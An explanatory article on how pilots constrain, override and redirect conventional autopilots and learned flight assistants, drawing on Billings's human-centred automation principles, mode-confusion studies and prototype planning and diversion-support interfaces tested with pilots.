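# Directing learned flight automation: pilot constraints, preferences, overrides and changed goals

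## What does it mean for a pilot to direct a learned flight assistant?

Learned flight automation is software trained on recorded or simulated flights to fly an aircraft or advise its pilot. In a conventional autopilot, by contrast, engineers write the rules in advance, and the pilot directs it by selecting a mode, such as holding an altitude, and a target value. Learned controllers have so far flown mostly in simulators, on drones and in test aircraft. Whether they could be used in an ordinary cockpit depends partly on their directability, which is how easily and reliably a person can change what an automated system is doing while it operates. A directive is any instruction the pilot gives the system during that time.

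Suppose a learned assistant is flying an airliner to a diversion airport because a passenger has fallen ill. The captain tells it to stay above 10,000 feet, avoid the storm cell ahead, and go to a different airport closer to a hospital. A human first officer would do all of this and perhaps ask a question or two, but it takes some work to define what counts as obeying these instructions when software is flying.

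### Five kinds of directive

The altitude floor and the storm are constraints, limits that the aircraft must keep to. To obey the floor, the aircraft must stay at or above 10,000 feet for as long as the instruction stands. Complying most of the time isn't enough, since a flight can spend 99% of its time above the floor and still hit a ridge. The storm is harder to handle because it moves and the captain gave no distance. Something has to turn "avoid" into a region with a boundary and a margin, and redraw it as the radar picture changes. The captain also didn't say when the floor ends, and taken literally, it forbids landing. An assistant that can't represent "until the approach" will either stay at or above 10,000 feet or drop the limit at an arbitrary time.

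The different airport is a changed goal. The assistant has to abandon the old destination, along with its descent point and fuel reserve, but keep everything the captain did not cancel. Keeping the rest is easy to get wrong. A system that treats every new goal as a fresh start would lose the storm constraint, and the direct line to the new airport may run through the storm.

When the captain adds that a smooth ride matters more than saving five minutes, they are stating a preference, which tells the assistant what to favour among acceptable options. A single flight path can't show that the assistant followed it. With the preference, the assistant should choose smoother routes than it would have chosen without it, and should not break a constraint to do so. Every preference also implies how much of one thing to give up for another, such as how many extra minutes to accept for a given reduction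 in turbulence, but pilots will rarely state this.

A veto is the pilot's refusal of an action the system has proposed or begun. If the captain says "not left", the system should stop the left turn and not try a slightly different one thirty seconds later. But a veto doesn't specify what the aircraft should do instead, so the system needs a safe default. An override does specify this, because the pilot replaces the system's command with their own, for instance by moving the stick. Obeying an override means letting the pilot's command take effect promptly, without working against it or taking back control uninvited.

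Overrides are probably the easiest of the five to guarantee, since engineers can build the switch outside the learned part. They also burden the pilot most, because taking back control means losing the assistant's help. A captain who could only override the assistant would have to fly by hand around a storm while preparing for an unfamiliar runway.

Some directives turn out to be impossible to follow. After an engine failure, the aircraft may be unable to hold 10,000 feet. The assistant can then at best warn early, keep the deviation small and let the captain decide which directive to relax. Other directives are mistakes, such as a minimum altitude set below the terrain. An assistant could obey that directive perfectly and still hit the ground, so obedience and safety need separate tests.

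### What Billings asked of cockpit automation

The idea that pilots should direct their automation is much older than learned controllers. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Billings (1991) tried to supply one in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA Ames technical memorandum. He was responding in part to a series of accidents and incidents in which the equipment had worked as designed but in a mode that did not suit the situation, such as the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 on approach to Bangalore.

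The argument starts from regulations that make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant nearly unlimited authority to match. So the pilot must actually be in command, which requires being involved in the operation and informed enough to be involved. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must be predictable. A pilot who does not know what normal behaviour looks like cannot recognise a failure. Billings added that the automation should monitor the pilot too, and that each should have knowledge of the other's intent.

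Billings derived a list of attributes for automation from these principles, and two of them come close to a definition of obedience. Automation should be subordinate, meaning that it should not assume command except in situations defined beforehand. It should also be dependable, which for Billings meant doing what the pilot orders, never doing what the pilot has forbidden, and never making matters worse. Billings called some electronic engine controllers of the time potentially insubordinate because they cut an engine to idle when they detected an overspeed, whether or not the other engines were running, and the crew could not lock the feature out.

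The memorandum also arranged the pilot's possible roles on a scale:

- **Direct manual control.** The pilot flies with little or no help.
- **Assisted manual control.** The pilot flies with aids such as a flight director, which displays steering cues.
- **Shared control.** The pilot moves the stick, and computers shape and limit the result, as on the A320.
- **Management by delegation.** The pilot hands over particular tasks, such as holding a heading or capturing a navigation path.
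- **Management by consent.** The automation works towards goals by itself, but waits for approval before each new phase of flight or critical procedure.
- **Management by exception.** The automation does everything that the mission requires unless the pilot objects.
- **Autonomous operation.** The automation follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the pilot.

In the diversion, a captain using management by delegation works out the route to the new airport and enters it into the autopilot piece by piece. Under management by consent, the assistant plots the route and waits for the captain's approval. Under management by exception, the aircraft is already turning and the captain's silence counts as agreement, so the captain's control depends on how quickly a veto takes effect.

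Billings leaned towards management by consent, particularly for future "smart" systems, because asking for approval keeps the pilot aware of what the machine is about to do. The A320 was the first aircraft Billings knew of that worked this way. It would not begin a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot enabled it. The weakness is that people get used to saying yes without thinking, and Billings conceded that nobody yet knew how to prevent this.

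A more mundane observation in the memorandum seems at least as important: aircraft were often easier to control than to manage. Changing the route in the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route, took so much typing that pilots would switch to a simpler mode and lose some of the full system's protection. Nobody disputed the pilot's authority in these cases, but using it was too slow.

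Billings allowed in the memorandum that a cockpit tool might have some capacity to learn, but argued that decision-making systems should probably not be adaptable, since adaptation makes them harder to predict. Captains put up with inexperienced copilots who learn on the job, but Billings thought they would have less confidence in a machine whose inner workings were unclear. Engineers can meet part of this objection by freezing a learned system before it flies, so that it no longer changes with experience. Freezing does not address Billings's warning that a wider repertoire of behaviours is harder for pilots to foresee, and makes it harder for them to notice when something has gone wrong, even if the system is working to specification.

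### Observability, predictability and directability

A decade later, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argued that many systems combining people and machines work only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate badly, although investigators tend to blame human error when such systems fail. The paper reduced the earlier list to two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in.

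To direct an assistant "fluently", a pilot needs more than an off switch. If a flight management system takes three minutes of typing to accept a new destination, the pilot can direct it in principle but effectively can't during a busy descent.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) made predictability a separate third property, alongside observability and directability, in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work jointly with people. They define observability as making one's status and one's knowledge of the task and surroundings visible to others. Predictability means that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own. Directability covers explicit commands and softer influences such as suggestions and warnings. All three apply in both directions, so an assistant that warns the captain about terrain is, by these definitions, directing the captain. Johnson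 and colleagues wanted designers to provide enough of each property to support the work that the two parties share, rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as bad as too little.

They also use the example of a blind person and a guide dog to explain why a need for direction appears. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but it also creates a new need, which is to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a captain who hands the flying to an assistant needs to direct it, and a more capable assistant leaves more to direct.

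In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) judged that directability had received much less attention than the other two members of the trio, and that most AI systems offered very little of it. They also argued that people grow more confident in a teammate when they can limit or quickly change its actions, and tend to become mistrustful and overly cautious when they cannot.

It is unclear how well the framework carries over to learned flight systems, because most of its practical record comes from ground robots. Johnson and colleagues developed their example in a virtual robotics competition with 26 teams, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses coactive design for its supervision interfaces. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey that applies the framework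 to learned agents, faults it for leaving out robustness and security. Good teamwork does not follow automatically either. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites evidence that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The three properties are best read as a list of what a designer must provide, not as a method for getting it from a trained system.

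### What a learned policy is

A policy, usually written π, is a function from situations to actions. If *s* is the situation (altitude, speed, position, weather, fuel) and *a* is the action (a bank angle, a thrust setting), then *a* = π(*s*). A flight results from evaluating π many times a second.

In a learned policy, π is usually a neural network. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple curve. The output feeds the next layer, and the last layer produces an action. A network may have thousands of weights or billions. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good, and no single weight corresponds to anything like "respect the altitude floor".

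"Good" needs a definition, and in reinforcement learning the definition is a reward, a number that the training program assigns at each step. It might subtract points for fuel and delay and a great many points for a crash. The policy practises in a simulator, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned more. What it tries to maximise is the expected total

*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

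where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The E stands for an average over the training distribution, the range of situations that the simulator produces, each weighted by how often it comes up. A high score therefore speaks for performance on average, in situations like those in training. Other policies learn by imitating recorded pilots, and the same limit applies to them.

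The reward is normally used only in the simulator. A frozen policy isn't scored during the flight, so the captain's displeasure has no effect on it unless somebody has built a way for the system to receive that feedback.

### Where the instruction enters

With a rule-based mode, an engineer can identify where the pilot's instruction acts. The pilot selects 10,000 feet, the number goes into a formula, and the formula commands a climb or descent in proportion to the altitude error. Pilots may still misunderstand the rule. Billings describes aircraft that approached a selected altitude so fast that pilots doubted the aircraft would level off. When the pilots intervened to slow the climb, they cancelled the function that would have levelled the aircraft off. Still, the rule linking the instruction to the aircraft's behaviour was written down, so anyone could trace afterwards what had happened.

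A learned policy has no such link by default. If the captain's floor is not among the inputs, π(*s*) is the same whatever the captain says. The floor, *f*, has to be an input, so that *a* = π(*s*, *f*), but adding it does not ensure that the policy uses it. Suppose that *f* was 5,000 feet in every training flight. A policy that ignores *f* and always stays above 5,000 feet would earn the same reward as one that uses *f*, so training would not favour the one that uses it. To get a policy that uses *f*, the trainers have to vary it and make the reward depend on it. If they vary it between 3,000 and 12,000 feet, a captain who asks for 14,000 feet is setting a floor outside the training range.

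A learned policy follows an instruction only if it learned to in training, or if engineers added a component that makes the system comply. That component might be a planner that turns the instruction into waypoints the policy can already fly to, a module that checks each command against the altitude floor, or a disconnect switch. A policy can fail to follow the captain's instruction simply because it never received it, so the failure doesn't imply resistance. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction without trying to prevent it, is a separate issue.

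### Advisers and controllers

How much a missed instruction matters depends on whether the assistant advises the captain or controls the aircraft. An adviser shows a route to the new airport, which the captain flies or enters into the flight management system. If the route goes below the altitude floor, the captain sees the problem and rejects the route, losing some time. A controller's output moves the aircraft directly, so the same error makes the aircraft descend below the floor.

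Billings favoured starting smart systems on non-critical functions, and described decision aids that offered pilots and air traffic controllers options and left the choice to them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) similarly includes deferring to people among its fourteen rules for joint work with machines.

But the protection an adviser offers depends on how well the captain checks its advice. Billings expected pilots to rely on reliable automation, "because they will", and warned that a poor decision from a machine may be much harder to spot than a misbehaving subsystem. A route that clips the edge of the storm looks much like one that clears it. A captain who has accepted two hundred good routes in a row may well accept the bad one too, and the adviser is then in effect choosing the route.

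## How do pilots direct a conventional autopilot, and how reliably does it obey?

Airline pilots already direct an autopilot, which moves the aircraft without waiting for approval. They would probably expect a learned controller to be at least as easy to direct, so the autopilot is the natural baseline. A pilot can change the heading with a single knob and know what the aircraft will do, but the most automated layer of the same system regularly surprises pilots.

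### Three layers of control

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) distinguishes three ways of controlling an airliner's path. The pilot can fly by hand, or set a target on the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons under the windscreen, and engage a mode that holds it. The autopilot can also follow a route that the pilots have typed into the flight management system as waypoints with altitudes and speeds.

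On an Airbus, the pilot pulls a knob on the panel to make the autopilot fly the number in the window (selected guidance), or pushes it to let the flight management system control that part of the flight (managed guidance). Boeing pilots instead press buttons such as LNAV (lateral navigation), which follows the stored route across the map, and VNAV (vertical navigation), which follows the route's altitudes and speeds. Pilots can combine the two kinds of guidance, for instance by letting LNAV steer while they control the descent from the panel.

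*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) explains that a panel mode captures one target and holds it until the pilot changes something, while the flight management system works through a sequence of targets without further input. Typing that sequence takes time, so experienced pilots choose between the two partly by how busy they are. In Sarter and Woods's simulator session, 11 of 14 experienced pilots used the panel for a speed-restricted climb at low altitude. For an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, where they had time to type, 11 of the 14 used the flight management system's VNAV mode.

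### One descent, step by step

Suppose an aircraft is level at 24,000 feet. Air traffic control tells the crew to cross a waypoint 40 nautical miles ahead at 12,000 feet, then descend to 8,000. The pilot sets 8,000 on the panel, types 12,000 next to the waypoint in the flight management system, and presses VNAV.

VNAV will not take the aircraft below the altitude set on the panel. If the pilot forgets to lower that altitude from 24,000 feet, the aircraft stays level and slows down when it reaches the point where the descent should begin. This had surprised some of the pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed. Sherry, Feary and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* that, with 8,000 feet on the panel, VNAV captures the stored restriction's altitude first. If the aircraft reaches 12,000 feet before the waypoint, it levels off there,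 then continues towards 8,000 feet after the waypoint.

The same entries give a different result if the pilot selects flight level change mode. The engines go to idle, the nose moves up or down to hold the speed, and the aircraft descends to the altitude set on the panel, regardless of any restriction on the way. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose crew used this mode on an approach in 2007. The captain told the first officer to pull up when the aircraft was about 600 feet below the minimum altitude for a waypoint it had not yet reached.

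Typing the restriction does not guarantee that the aircraft will meet it either. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, note that the pilot still has to work out the necessary descent rate from the distance, the ground speed and the altitude to lose. At a ground speed of 300 knots, an aircraft covers 40 nautical miles in 8 minutes, so it must descend at 1,500 feet per minute to lose 12,000 feet. If a tailwind raises the ground speed to 360 knots, the aircraft has less than 7 minutes and must descend at 1,800 feet per minute. The pilot then has to find a combination of speed, thrust and airbrakes that achieves this rate safely.

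Near 8,000 feet the autopilot starts to level off, a phase that pilots call altitude capture. The autopilot in Sherry, Feary and colleagues, in *Autopilot Tutor*, captures an altitude along a curve with a constant acceleration of 0.03 g, or about 0.97 feet per second squared. If *v* is the descent rate and *a* the acceleration, the height that the aircraft needs to stop descending is

*h* = *v*² / 2*a*.

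At a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, capture begins about 320 feet above the target. Doubling the rate to 3,000 feet per minute quadruples that height to about 1,300 feet.

Turning the vertical speed wheel on this autopilot normally sets how fast the aircraft climbs or descends towards the selected altitude. During a capture, turning the wheel cancels the capture, and the aircraft flies on past that altitude.

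The flight mode annunciator, a line of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the active modes throughout. On the research autopilot that Sherry and colleagues analysed, PITCH and IDLE THRUST mean the aircraft is descending with its engines at idle and adjusting its pitch to hold its speed. Once it levels off, the text changes to THRUST and HOLD, because thrust now controls the speed while the aircraft holds its altitude. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, recommends announcing altitude capture as a separate mode, because the pilot's actions may have different effects during capture.

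### What the pilot can count on

A conventional autopilot can do only a small, fixed set of things. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry and colleagues, describes a training program built from the software of a real autopilot and reduces everything that autopilot can do to five outputs.

| Output | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Altitude target | Panel altitude, current altitude, none |
| Speed target | Panel speed, current speed, maximum, minimum |
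| Vertical speed target | Panel value, current value, none |
| Thrust | Maximum, idle, or whatever holds the speed |
| Pitch | Whatever holds the speed, the vertical speed or the altitude |

Multiplying these out gives 324 combinations, and the software permits only some of them. An engineer can list every one and test it.

Pilots also know in advance how the autopilot will respond to an input. If air traffic control says "turn left heading 270", the pilot dials 270 and pushes the heading button, and the aircraft turns to 270. The formula works for any number the knob accepts, even if no one has flown that heading from that position before. A learned policy has no such guarantee outside the situations it was trained on. The autopilot's command changes as soon as the pilot engages the mode, although a heavy aircraft may take a while to follow, and the display shows that the system has accepted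 the instruction. If the pilot dislikes the result, they can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel.

A conventional autopilot has a small vocabulary, so most of what a captain might say to a first officer has no equivalent. There is no knob for "stay clear of that storm" or "a smooth ride matters more than five minutes". The flight management system does accept one preference, the cost index, which is the cost of time relative to the cost of fuel. A higher value makes the aircraft fly faster and burn more fuel. Otherwise, pilots have to translate what they want into headings, speeds and altitudes. This is tedious, but it leaves the interpreting to the pilot, who understands the purpose.

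### Disconnection, override and envelope limits

The US certification rule for airliner autopilots is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in title 14 of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It requires a quick-disengagement control for each pilot, on both control wheels for the autopilot and on the thrust levers for the automatic thrust. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. When the autopilot disengages, pilots must get a warning they can both see and hear. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the system failed to disengage on command.

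A pilot overrides the autopilot by applying force to the controls without switching it off first. The rule requires that this create no potential hazard. The FAA circular recommends that the autopilot disengage when the pilot applies significant force, and gives 25 pounds at the control column or wheel as a suitable level on some aircraft outside the approach phase. It also accepts designs in which the autopilot safely stays engaged. If the pilot pushes steadily but too gently to disengage the autopilot, the automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to relieve steady forces, could move further and further against the pilot. The aircraft would then lurch when the autopilot disengaged. The circular therefore says that the trim should not oppose the pilot in this way.

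The same rule requires displays to show active and armed modes and any automatic change between modes, and the position of a switch does not count as an indication. Rosenkrans reports that the 2006 amendment was the first to the rule since 1964, and that while drafting it the FAA had called pilots' poor awareness of modes a significant safety vulnerability. But the rule only requires manufacturers to minimise confusion and sets no limit on how often pilots may misread the system, whereas a flight test can show fairly directly whether the disconnect button works.

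Sometimes the automation is meant to override a pilot's instruction, because the rule requires protection against flying too fast or too slow. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects a climb too steep for the engines to sustain, the aircraft slows, and the autopilot switches from the selected climb rate to a mode that protects the speed. This priority is sensible, but the pilot needs to know about it. When Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots what would happen, 11 could not answer correctly.

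Flight-envelope protection applies similar limits to the pilot's own inputs. An Airbus A320 in normal operation has hard limits, so the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. A Boeing 777 has soft limits, so the control wheel pushes back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can go further by pushing harder.

A hard limit lets a pilot in an emergency use full stick without judging how much the aircraft can take. It also blocks a pilot who has a good reason to exceed it, and it relies on correct sensor data. It is called hard because the pilot can't override it, but it can still fail, since after some faults the A320's computers fall back to control laws without it. A soft limit lets the pilot exceed it, even if the pilot is disoriented and pushing the wrong way. Anyone who wants a learned assistant to obey overrides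 will also have to choose between hard and soft limits.

### How vertical navigation picks targets and modes

Most of the trouble with conventional autopilots comes from VNAV. Pressing the VNAV button starts a set of decision rules that select targets and modes for the pilot and continue to do so as the flight develops, whereas pressing the heading button simply selects a behaviour. Sherry and colleagues report that a typical VNAV function chooses its altitude target from a list of 16 and its speed target from a list of 26. Pilots generally know only the few that come up often.

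In the descent, VNAV tries to follow a path that the flight management system has computed from the cruise altitude down to the final approach. The path is fixed in space and designed to save fuel and time while accounting for altitude and speed restrictions. The pilot engages VNAV with one button, and it then switches automatically between six behaviours, depending on where the aircraft is relative to the path. If air traffic control starts the descent early, VNAV usually descends at a fixed, gentle rate until it meets the path. If the descent starts late, it sets the engines to idle, may raise the target speed, and often prompts the pilot to use the airbrakes. It can also follow the path, level off at a restriction, descend to protect the speed, or descend in a holding pattern until the pilot intervenes.

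The cockpit generally does not show the triggers for some of these changes. When the aircraft is too fast on the path, typically by 20 knots, VNAV stops following the path and controls speed instead. The mode text is also ambiguous. In the function that Sherry and colleagues analysed, PITCH and IDLE THRUST can stand for four different behaviours, including catching up with the path from above and converging on it from below.

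A pilot who misreads the situation may then give an instruction that has no useful effect. Suppose air traffic control asks for a faster descent, and the pilot extends the airbrakes. In many modes this would steepen the descent. But if VNAV is following its path, the descent stays the same even though everything is working correctly, and the engines may add thrust to make up for the drag.

Many pilots avoid VNAV during descent and approach. In a survey of 203 pilots at a major US airline, cited by Sherry and colleagues, 73% used VNAV in the climb, 20% in the descent and 5% on approach. Pilots avoid it partly because it is confusing and partly because air traffic controllers issue short-term instructions during descents, which a system built around a long-term plan handles poorly. Sherry and colleagues proposed giving the path its own button, or putting a small screen on the VNAV button to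 show what pressing it would do.

### How often pilots lose track

Vakil and Hansman found a similar pattern in reports that flight crews voluntarily filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1990 and 1994. A keyword search returned 300 reports, of which 184 concerned problems between crews and automation, and 63% of those problems involved the control of altitude and speed. The 63% is a share of reported problems, not a failure rate for vertical modes. It may also overstate how many of all such problems these modes cause, because radar measures altitude more precisely than horizontal position, so pilots may be more likely to report altitude errors than sideways ones.

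Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Because so few pilots replied, those with complaints may be overrepresented. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft and saw much the same difficulties.

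Sarter and Woods designed the third study, an experiment, around the problems found in the first two. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them what they expected the system to do next.

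Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a crossing restriction. The unusual situations went much worse:

- Asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 described pulling the throttles back without disconnecting the automatic throttles. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles would push them forward again.
- Asked to leave the approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's guidance beams, seven knew no way of doing so. Another seven mixed methods that work with methods that don't.
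- Only five could predict both of the main mode indications during takeoff.
- Eight engaged the approach mode without first lowering the panel altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

Seven pilots also typed in new targets at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would use them. Five of the seven were among the six trainees, so experience helps with this mistake. It helped less with the situations that seldom arise in ordinary flying. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge.

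The pilots were volunteers on one type of aircraft, flying without the colleague who would normally cross-check them, and several of the results are based on what they said they would do. Some insisted they would have held the throttles back by hand. Still, the takeoff and approach questions concern two of the most basic directives, "stop" and "do something else", and most of the group did not reliably know how to give them.

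Johnson and Pritchett tested whether pilots would notice that the autopilot was following the wrong instruction. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches and asked for a descent angle of 3.2 degrees, which an experimenter entered for them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter engaged vertical speed mode instead, and the autopilot correctly followed the resulting command to descend at 3,200 feet per minute. The original A320 panel displayed both settings as "-32". Ten of the twelve did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off its path, and only one identified the wrong mode. The conditions were deliberately hard, since none of the pilots had flown an A320 and the briefing encouraged them to look outside for the runway.

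Both experiments are about thirty years old, and displays have improved since, but the problem persists. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though the display drew a green box around each one. An FAA-backed review found that mode confusion errors continue to occur, according to Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022).

Engineers are much better placed than pilots to foresee such surprises. Rosenkrans describes a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that modelled a simplified autopilot for a regional jet and used software to search its combinations of modes and inputs. Even a partial search found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and unintended side effects. The team could do this because the autopilot's rules were in a form that software could search. A rule-based autopilot is predictable in the sense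 that anyone with the rules and enough time can work out what an input will do. But a pilot halfway through a descent has to work it out from memory and a line of abbreviations, and often gets it wrong.

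## What ways of directing a smarter assistant have been designed and tried with pilots?

Researchers have tried several ways of letting pilots tell a machine more than an autopilot panel can accept. In some prototypes, pilots call up named plans, set limits for a route planner, or move sliders to show what matters most. Others point out problems and leave the planning to the pilot. The trials took place in simulators or at desktop computers, usually with a few dozen pilots or fewer.

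### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman's Playbook borrows from team sports, where a coach calls a play that everyone has practised, perhaps with a variation, instead of telling each player where to run. In aviation, a play is a named plan, agreed before the flight, that divides tasks between pilot and machine and includes some settings the pilot can change. A captain with a sick passenger might call a "medical diversion" play and set it to give more weight to nearby hospitals.

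The pilot decides when to call a play. Miller and Parasuraman were wary of systems that take over tasks without being told to, because this takes the power to delegate away from the person. But plays carry the risk that pilots will lose track of what the automation is doing, as they often do with VNAV, which also starts a long plan at the press of one button.

NASA built plays into a series of prototypes that Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe in *Human-Automation Teaming*. NASA began by studying whether one pilot could fly an airliner with help from automation and an operator on the ground. In an early version, five dispatchers and five airline pilots worked at a ground station with a planning tool that recommended diversion airports. They liked the tool, but one participant could not tell whether it prioritised weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

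The team then settled on three elements for what it called human-autonomy teaming:

- **Transparency.** The operator can see the reasons behind a recommendation.
- **Two-way communication.** The operator can discuss goals with the automation and change them, as well as receive its output.
- **Human-directed execution.** The automation can prepare an action, but a person makes the final decision and carries it out. This is close to Billings's management by consent.

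All three come from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work as a team. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes one routine from this training, in which a pilot says "I intend to turn right", a colleague checks that this fits the plan, and both watch the result. For automation to take part, engineers have to give it a way to announce what it is about to do and receive the answer.

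The revised ground station had 13 plays for different problems. When the operator called one, a checklist appeared with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The planner showed recommended airports and the factors behind each recommendation, with a slider to set the weight of each factor. An operator who cared more about arriving early than about the services at the airport could make that trade-off explicit by moving two sliders, then ask for a new list.

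Four dispatchers and two pilots tried this station after three and a half hours of training. In each of two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming tools and one without, they followed about 30 aircraft and handled six diversions. They preferred the version with the tools, and both their own ratings and measurements of their gaze indicated a lower workload with it. But that version also had an alerting system that monitored the fleet, so the plays and sliders may not be what produced these results.

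A cockpit version did less well when twelve airline pilots each flew three emergencies with the tools and three without. The pilots preferred having the tools, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in their ratings of workload, trust or awareness of the situation. Five of the twelve never moved a slider, and two more did so in only one scenario. Most of them apparently did not need the sliders during an emergency, or did not think of using them. They had received little training on the tools, so practice might have changed these results.

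### Giving limits to a route planner

A pilot can also state what a route must avoid and leave the search to a computer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared this with two alternatives. Thirty airline pilots sat at a computer with a weather map and decided how to reroute four flights around storms. Each pilot used one of three versions of the planner:

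- **Sketching.** The pilot clicked on waypoints to draw a route, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and recommended altitudes.
- **Constraints.** The pilot could also set the destination and the maximum turbulence and precipitation, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination.

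In the second and third versions, the computer solved a problem of the form

minimise length(*r*), subject to turbulence(*r*) ≤ *T* and precipitation(*r*) ≤ *P*,

where *r* is a route and *T* and *P* are the limits. It checked the limits against the weather forecast, which it treated as certain.

The computer's help led pilots to choose a better route on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, where a storm blocked the way and the northern detour had better winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, four went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of these ten had never looked at the winds.

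Layton and colleagues chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the planner handled it badly. When pilots allowed no turbulence or precipitation, the planner sent the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. When they allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it found a more sensible route to the west. The pilots who asked for the smoothest flight therefore got the more dangerous route. The planner met their limits but could not represent the chance that the forecast was wrong.

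One of the ten pilots who sketched routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the constraint tool and four of the ten who received an automatic suggestion. Smith, McCoy and colleagues say in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. This figure compares four pilots with one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time.

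The first flight gives better evidence that the design changed how pilots thought. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's routes, 18 took its northern detour, which was acceptable but passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed further from the storm. This difference is very unlikely to be chance. Layton and colleagues attribute it to sketchers having to zoom in to draw the next leg, which showed them how near the direct line came to the storm. Several wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map and saw nothing wrong.

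On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion also worked out alternatives in detail. But several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then fell back on the computer's route without examining it as critically. Sketching could also produce a poor route. One sketcher went all the way around the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

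No route was clearly right on the fourth flight. An isolated storm was drifting north-east, and 17 pilots passed north of it to save time and fuel. Another 10 went south, accepting three more minutes and about 2% more fuel for a wider margin from the storm. A planner with one fixed trade-off would not have suited both groups, which is a good reason to let pilots state preferences.

### Support without a recommendation

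If finished routes discourage pilots from looking closely, a designer could leave them out. Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) with 32 professional pilots, who chose diversion airports in an A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. Each pilot used one of four systems: recommendations, continuous support, both together, or a plain table of airport data.

With continuous support, the tablet showed nearby airports throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway. When an emergency occurred, the pilot selected the type of emergency and the tablet updated the highlights. For instance, a 16-knot crosswind might matter only after an engine failure. With continuous support alone, the tablet never ranked the airports or proposed one.

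In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing. The recommendation system proposed Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other aircraft that would also be heading there. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots consider factors the system left out. Pilots who had both recommendations and continuous support also decided faster. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and five of the pilots with continuous support alone used a plan they had prepared before the emergency.

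This design gives pilots less to direct, since the machine only draws attention to facts and the pilot decides. That makes it attractive for an adviser, but a controller can't work this way because it has to command something at every moment. At most, a controller could be paired with a display of this kind, so that the pilot is already thinking about alternatives when the controller needs redirecting.

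The recommendation system did accept directives. It gave each airport a score,

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where each *s* measures how well the airport meets one criterion, such as a minimum amount of remaining fuel, and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. Missing a criterion cost more than exceeding it earned. Pilots could edit the criteria and watch the ranking change.

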